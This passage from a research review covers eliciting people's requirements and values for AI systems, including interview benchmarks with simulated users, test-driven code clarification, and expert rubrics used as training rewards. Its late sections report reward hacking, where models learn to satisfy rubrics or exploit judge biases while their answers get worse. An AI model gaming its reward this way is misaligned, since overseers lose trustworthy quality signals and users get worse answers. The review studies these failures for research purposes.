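The dialogue needed only four to six examples per person. For the dilemmas, though, it took more than 18 minutes on average, compared with 12 minutes for labelling 50 cases, and the network trained on 30 of those labels predicted people's judgments better. Dialogue seems most useful when a person's criteria are hard to learn from a few dozen labels, as they were for respect.

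The advantage over explanations alone is also hard to interpret, because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. At least five said in interviews that the suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier report on the same studies, explains that the version without dialogue used only what people had written before they saw any suggestions. If a suggestion changed someone's mind, that version would score badly even if it had captured their original view perfectly. Comparing labels from before and after the dialogue would show how much of the gain came from people changing their minds.

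Blair and colleagues designed the dialogue to help people reconsider their preferences. Like Tversky, they believe that people partly construct their preferences as they answer. On that view, the later labels are better, but they also partly depend on whatever the language model suggested.

### Revising what stakeholders wrote

A language model can also work from a statement that someone has already written. In January 2026, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, asked 26 software engineering students and professionals in Germany to write five requirements each for a new program for writing code. Each requirement followed the pattern "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". A moderator gave the requirements to a language model, along with details such as the person's age and work experience, and the model rewrote the requirements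 to be clearer and more complete.

Participants then compared the 130 revisions with the original requirements. The median rating was "better" for fit with what they had meant, readability, reasoning and lack of ambiguity. In 43% of cases they said the revision had added something important that they hadn't stated, and in 35% they said it had helped them understand their own requirement.

The 26 participants reported factual or logical errors in seven of the 130 revisions. The ten experienced participants found six of these among their 50 revisions, and the 16 less experienced participants found one among their 80, though they may have missed some. Participants also made nine comments about lost meaning or a shift in focus, and one person said a revision had missed the core of the requirement. The questionnaire did not ask whether people had wanted each added detail, so the study can't show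 how many unwanted additions they let through.

The ratings measure perceived quality, and participants knew that an AI had written the revisions. They also had no chance to improve their statements unaided. Bond and colleagues' students added objectives after only a warning, so participants here might have recovered some of the same details by looking again. And when someone recognises a detail in a revision as important, they may have forgotten to mention it, or they may never have wanted it until they read it.

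### Interviewing a simulated customer

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) measured what an interviewer failed to uncover, which ratings can't show, by giving a simulated customer hidden requirements. Three doctoral students turned descriptions of 101 websites into complete lists of requirements, then wrote a short opening request for each website that left out many of the details. One request might be for a website that searches for stocks and generates reports. The omitted details, about six per website, became the hidden requirements. A language model played the customer and revealed a hidden requirement only when asked a relevant question.

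Seven language models conducted the interviews, asking up to 20 questions in each. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements on average. GPT-5.2 nearly always used all 20 questions and uncovered 13%. When the models reasoned before each question, they asked relevant ones earlier but often stopped sooner, and DeepSeek V3.2 uncovered only 19% of the requirements.

DeepSeek uncovered nearly half of the requirements about content and how users interact with the site, but only 1% of those about visual style. The other models did no better on style. A checklist might close this gap, and Jin and colleagues propose giving interviewers a structured map of the types of requirement to cover.

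*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) used larger projects: 341 games, small applications and websites. The opening requests were about a dozen words long, while the hidden requirements documents contained 193 requirements on average. Six models interviewed three types of simulated user, which were based on conversations between real developers and coding agents. A question counted as useful if the exchange clarified at least one hidden requirement. Each model then wrote its own requirements document, which scored 1 for each hidden requirement it covered, 0 for each it omitted and −1 for each it contradicted.

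| Simulated user | Useful questions | Requirements clarified per question | Average document score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives precise answers | 0.45 | 2.38 | 0.61 |
| Gives vague answers | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Changes requirements along the way | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Even with the precise user, more than half of the questions clarified nothing. The share that did clarify something was lower with the vague user, partly because the measure depends on the answer as well as the question, and this user was told to leave details out.

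Asking questions first still raised the average document score, from 0.21 when the models wrote from the opening request alone to 0.49. Programs built from the documents also improved. On the website tasks, for example, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.66. This increase probably overstates the benefit for real customers, because the hidden documents came partly from the tests and grading criteria for the same tasks, so the simulated user's answers could reveal what the graders would check.

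GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest share of useful questions (0.20), but its documents scored highest (0.73). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of useful questions (0.33) and one of the lowest document scores (0.36). With the precise user, GPT-5.6-Sol usually stopped after two or three rounds and clarified 1.4 requirements per question, so it probably inferred most of the 193 requirements from its knowledge of similar software. Inferring requirements this way works well for a conventional game or shop, but a model would need to ask more questions of someone who wants something unusual.

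### One test that separates two meanings

A person who answers a question in words still has to work out what the answer implies. A system can instead show the person one implication and ask whether it is right. *ClarifySTL* does this with signals over time, and *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a similar method for ordinary programs. Each TiCoder question is a test, made up of an input and the output a program should give for it.

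*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers, which can reasonably be read in two ways. Given the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another may want [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that appears more than once.

TiCoder has a language model write many candidate programs and tests, then runs every program on every test. It prefers the test that splits the programs most evenly:

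score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

Suppose there are five candidate programs. Two keep the first copy of each number, one keeps a single copy of each and sorts them, and two remove every number that appears more than once.

| Proposed test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3] | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| [3, 1, 3] gives [1, 3] | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
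| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The system therefore asks the user about the third test. If the user accepts it, only the two candidate programs that drop repeated numbers remain. If the user rejects it, the other three remain, and a second test can show whether the result should be sorted. The user can resolve the ambiguity this way without having to notice it in the sentence.

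The proposed output is often wrong, so users have to be ready to reject it. On two standard sets of programming problems, the first test TiCoder proposed matched the intended behaviour for 61% of the problems in one set and 73% in the other.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tried the method with 15 programmers. Nine came from academia, though Lahiri calls the group professional developers. In each of three tasks, participants tried to find the correct program among five suggestions, using a different assistant each time. They were right 40% of the time without tests, 84% when they first accepted or rejected two tests, and 64% when they had to supply the tests' outputs themselves. The 64% result was not significantly better than the result without tests. Participants reported a lower mental workload with both kinds of test.

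A wrong answer does as much harm as in the polyhedral method, because TiCoder discards every program that contradicts it, including the correct one. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran larger tests in which the answers came from a reference solution and were always correct. In one test, one question raised GPT-4's success rate from 67% to 82%, and four more raised it to 84%. They describe such results as an upper bound for real users.

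Tests can also expose gaps in formal requirements. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote and expert reviewers labelled "strong", for finding the elements that two lists share. It required that if an element is in the result, it is in both lists, and that the result contains no repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], but an empty list also satisfies the specification. The specification needed "if and only if" instead of "if", the same distinction that practitioners disagreed about when reading conditionals. An automated check found the gap by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and testing whether the specification rejected them.

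Among methods for eliciting written requirements, judging a test is the most similar to comparing two trajectories, because people respond to a consequence and leave the program to work out the rule. The evidence from tests carries over only partly, since a test has a right answer that the user can often calculate, while the better of two nights in the greenhouse may depend on how much fuel a seedling is worth. A test is also much shorter than most trajectories. The TiCoder study shares a limitation with many of the comparison experiments, because the researchers told participants what the program was supposed to do. The study shows that tests help people recognise a program that meets a given goal, but tests might help less when the goal is still unclear.

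### Respondents with a finished list

The two interview benchmarks go further, because their simulated respondents have a complete list of requirements from the start. If an interviewer asks how humid the greenhouse may get, a simulated grower looks up the figure, but a real grower may never have considered it, or may answer, perhaps wrongly, that humidity doesn't matter because the vents keep the air dry. The best interviewer in the benchmark is the one that extracts the list fastest, whereas a good interviewer of the real grower would have to help form a preference or suggest checking the vents.

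The checks on the simulators don't show that real customers have a finished list of requirements. Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews with people and compared when the simulated customer and the human revealed a requirement. Agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is evidence that the simulator times its answers realistically. The interviews also came from research that Jin and colleagues describe as relying on students or on people playing stakeholders.

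In a test by Chen and colleagues, two people read transcripts and correctly identified which of the three types of simulated user appeared in them 95.8% of the time. The simulated users may still differ from real ones. Even the user who changes requirements works from a fixed document, against which the benchmark scores the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may not capture the diversity of real developers.

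Designers can give a simulated respondent false beliefs, as Ruan and colleagues did with their simulated programmers, but they have to choose which ones to include. Li and colleagues tested simulation more directly by having language models answer as invented people with biographies. The results resembled those from human participants on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on questions about stealing bread. Perhaps people are less likely to have a ready answer to a moral question, or perhaps the biographies left out details that affect how people answer one.

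It's unclear whether the benchmark scores overstate or understate how well models would interview real customers. Customers may have wishes they can't put into words, which would make an interview harder. But they also volunteer information, which the simulated customer in *ReqElicitGym* never does.

A simulated respondent with a fixed list also can't show whether leading questions change what people want. The studies with people give mixed evidence. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of participants whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of participants who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely. But the study had only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, so it could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points on a single case. Opposite changes in different people would also have cancelled out, and the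 study didn't compare neutral questions with leading ones.

In interviews by Blair and colleagues, direct suggestions seem to have changed some people's definitions. The TiCoder study offers a smaller example, from a task to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who saw the proposed answer of 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. The proposal helped because it was correct, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have accepted 3 if the system had proposed that. On another task, however, all participants rejected incorrect proposals.

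None of these studies interviewed practising specialists such as physicians or pilots about their own work. Mircea and colleagues' participants come closest, as they described a kind of software they used themselves. Specialists might resist a bad suggestion more easily, but they might also accept one that sounds like standard practice in their field. An interviewer can reduce the risk by getting the person's own list first, as Bond and colleagues advise. If the transcript also marks which wishes appeared only after a suggestion, an analyst can ask about those again later.

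## Experts' grading criteria used as rewards, from 2024

Developers can also train a language model directly on an expert's rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer, usually with points. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and developers now use them for questions without a single right answer, such as what to tell the parent of a sick child. Each criterion is a requirement in prose, and the total score is a reward function, so a rubric can contain the mistakes people make when writing either one.

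### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second language model, the judge, checked them against the criteria. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is the number of points for a criterion, and c is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Training makes answers that score above the average of the 16 more likely and the rest less likely.

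In an invented example, a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever, and a physician writes three criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a paracetamol dose for the child's weight | 5 | yes | yes |
| Lists warning signs that need a doctor | 4 | yes | yes |
| Advises plenty of fluids | 3 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 12/12 = 1 |

Answer B also suggests aspirin if the fever lasts, although aspirin can cause a rare but life-threatening illness in children. The physician knows this but didn't think to write it down, so training makes answers like B more likely. With a fourth criterion, "recommends aspirin", at −8 points, answer B would have scored (12 − 8)/12 = 0.33 and answer A would have won. (Negative points usually don't count in the denominator.)

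The judge scores each answer only once, so a model can't collect the same points repeatedly, as the creature in Hungry-Thirsty could by drinking. But the judge has to interpret each criterion, so the consequences can't be computed as they can with a formula. For example, the judge might accept two warning signs when the physician had six in mind.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people set up automatic checks on a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The participants built software with language models for a living but weren't specialists in this task. They could ask GPT-4 to suggest criteria, write their own, or start by grading outputs as good or bad.

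Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of these two also gave some bad grades to be consistent with earlier ones. Shankar and colleagues call these changes in criteria "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what those criteria are partly by grading.

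The added criteria resemble the objectives that Bond and colleagues' students had left out. The two participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised what they had meant all along, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. A lowered standard would do more harm in a reward than in a check, because training is meant to improve on what the model can manage.

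Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. Their study had nine participants, who spent up to 40 minutes on a task that most of them hadn't chosen, so it can't establish that in general, but it does suggest treating criteria written in advance as a draft. One participant thought everyone should look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria, but Bond and colleagues advise people to write a list before they see any examples. An expert can do both by writing a list alone, grading a batch of answers, revising the list and then grading the first answers again. The revised list will still suit the answers the model gave before training, and training will change those answers.

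### How far experts agree

The best-known rubrics by specialists come from OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. HealthBench also has 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians graded answers against these so that OpenAI could compare their grades with a model's.

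Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

Differences in the physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish real differences of opinion from careless mistakes.

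Evaluative wording, such as "appropriate", made disagreement more likely, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of it. This fits the Dutch software project, where ambiguous wording caused few of the serious problems. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was phrased unclearly, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation.

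These figures measure whether physicians agree that an answer meets a criterion, not whether they would write the same criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), finance and legal experts wrote rubrics, and independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. That is high, but experts reviewing an existing list can easily miss criteria that were left out.

Experts also agree less where judgement matters most. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compared the figures that pairs of professionals used to value companies. In 66% of pairs, the professionals agreed within a set tolerance on the risk-free interest rate, which anyone can look up. Only 13% of pairs agreed on the cost of capital, which requires many judgements about the company. A rubric that accepts only one analyst's figure for the cost of capital trains the model to imitate that analyst.

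### Turning importance into points

Experts often label criteria "essential" or "optional", and someone then has to convert the labels into points. Gunjal and colleagues set essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3, so four optional criteria outweigh one essential criterion, just as in the driving rewards enough progress outweighed a crash.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the criteria and their labels and asked for a single mark from 1 to 10. Models trained on these marks did better overall than models trained on the weighted sum, but a single mark doesn't show which criteria the response met.

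*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) instead infers the points from each person's comparisons between answers. As in the polyhedral method, every preference rules out some weights. If none are left, no weighted sum of these criteria can reproduce the person's preferences. This suggests that the preferences are inconsistent or a criterion is missing, as does a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient that stays below 1.

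### New criteria from pairs of answers

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) extended rubrics while a model was training on them. People had written the original criteria, but a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, made all the comparisons used to add new ones. For each question, o3-mini received eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current version of the model in training and one from an earlier version. It then wrote about eight criteria per question for important differences that the rubric didn't cover.

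This comparison covers whole texts and its result is a sentence, so the result can describe something nobody had listed, which isn't possible when comparing nights described only by temperature and fuel.

Someone still has to know which difference between two answers is an improvement. In one example from Rezaei and colleagues, a rubric gives nine points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers say this. One adds an unnecessary remark about acid. The other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues consider desirable. A chemist would object, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

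Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that omissions can do. In each training step, the model's parameters move in a direction that depends on the reward, and

error in the step ≤ K × total weight of the omitted criteria

where K measures how strongly the model's choice of answers responds to its parameters. One omitted criterion worth eight points therefore has the same limit as eight worth one point each. The actual harm may be much smaller, for instance if the model never recommends aspirin anyway. The proof also assumes that the listed criteria and their weights are correct, so it doesn't cover the damage from a new criterion that is wrong.

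The results below compare training on the human-written rubrics alone with training on rubrics that o3-mini extended:

| Measure | Human-written rubric | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Score on human-written criteria, general questions | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Score on human-written criteria, science and mathematics | 39.2% | 41.5% |
| Multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) | 36.2% | 38.1% |
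| Wins against another model's answers (AlpacaEval) | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |

The first two rows are encouraging because the test rubrics contained none of the added criteria. The largest gain, 8.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. Comparing pairs of answers also worked better than looking for new criteria in single answers, a method that reached 48.1% on AlpacaEval before the length adjustment. The experiment doesn't show whether specialists would find better criteria than o3-mini if they compared the answers themselves.

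### Rubrics written by people and by models

A physician's time is expensive, so many developers have language models write the rubrics too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how well such rubrics identify the better of two answers, using 1,147 pairs on chat, coding, science and other subjects. Annotators had written between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers. The table shows how often three of the judges picked the answer that people preferred:

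| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The generated rubrics were often longer than the human ones but contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on which of five methods was used to generate them. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 75.4% of the time when given just two human criteria per question, but only 58.0% of the time with its own full rubric.

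In one case, an omission from the generated rubric reverses the judgement. A user asks what savings of 120,000 will be worth after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The generated rubric only checks the calculation, so the judge prefers an answer that assumes 3%.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues picked difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. They also treated the human rubrics as complete, so they counted it as an error when a model included an important criterion that the annotators had missed.

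In training, the source of the rubric has mattered less. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and scored them on 1,000 others with the physicians' criteria:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model that saw a good reference answer | 35.9% |

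A reference answer seems to give the model much of what it would otherwise lack. Physicians may also find it easier to write one than to list criteria, since they only have to answer the patient. Rezaei and colleagues found a slightly larger advantage for human-written rubrics, which led to better results than o3-mini's on seven of nine measures.

### High scores for worse answers

A model can learn to satisfy a rubric while its answers get worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated two causes of this problem by checking a model's answers with a panel of three stronger models (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

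The first cause is a judge that gives credit too easily. With a weaker judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credit early in medical training and 65% later. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. More than a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. Style guides for requirements have long recommended one demand per sentence, and the experts who wrote *PRBench* followed the same rule. Judges can also have biases unrelated to the criteria, such as favoring answers that contain self-praise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to study when a model starts to exploit them.

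The second cause is the rubric itself. After medical training with the better judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
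| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was for true content or for leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because a writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead. The fever rubric has the same gap, since all three of its criteria require something to be present.

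This evidence is limited because the panel consists of language models, which may be biased toward short answers, and no physicians compared the answers as a whole. A program also generated the training rubrics. Training on physicians' rubrics might do less damage, since those in HealthBench are less one-sided, with 76.1% of the weight on including things and 22.5% on correctness and avoidance. But the trained model's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, even though the panel judged that its answers had become worse. The scores that Gunjal and colleagues report may therefore overstate how much the answers improved.

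*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) suggests that human readers' rubrics can also favour what is easy to check. It analyses the marks that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 24 essays by language models and six by school students. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and all three readers gave every one of them full marks for spelling. The school students' essays did at least as well as any model's on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on these criteria. The sample is tiny, and the readers had helped to write the rubric after learning who wrote which essays.

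### Finding and correcting a missing criterion

An expert can fix a faulty rubric by removing or adding a criterion, which isn't possible with a neural network that has learned a reward from thousands of comparisons.

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce rubrics for finance questions. Experts write general guidance once, a language model researches and writes a rubric for each question, and a second model checks it. One rubric initially gave 25 points to an intermediate figure and 25 to each of the two ratios the question asked for. The review raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the intermediate figure to 15.

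Three analysts compared these rubrics with rubrics from expert-reviewed benchmarks on 45 questions, without knowing which was which. Each significantly preferred the generated ones. This is a better result for models than *RubricBench* found, but these models were newer, worked from expert guidance and could look up facts. The analysts worked for the company that led the project, and Lee and colleagues did not train a model on the rubrics.

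*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) finds omissions in a rubric by having a language model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might not penalise. A second model, which sees only the question and the answer, lists the answer's faults, and any relevant fault that the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. For the fever question, the first model could write the aspirin answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly alternates between attacking a rubric and repairing it.

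The method by Tkachenko and colleagues also adds criteria in other ways and removes misleading ones. When used to rank answers, its rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. This agreement is useful for imitating experts, but it can't show whether the method finds criteria that the experts forgot.

A physician could take the second model's place, since it is easier to notice aspirin in a bad answer than to think of it when writing a rubric from scratch. None of these experiments had specialists revise a rubric this way and then trained one model on the old version and another on the new. In such an experiment, physicians could compare the two models' answers without seeing either rubric.
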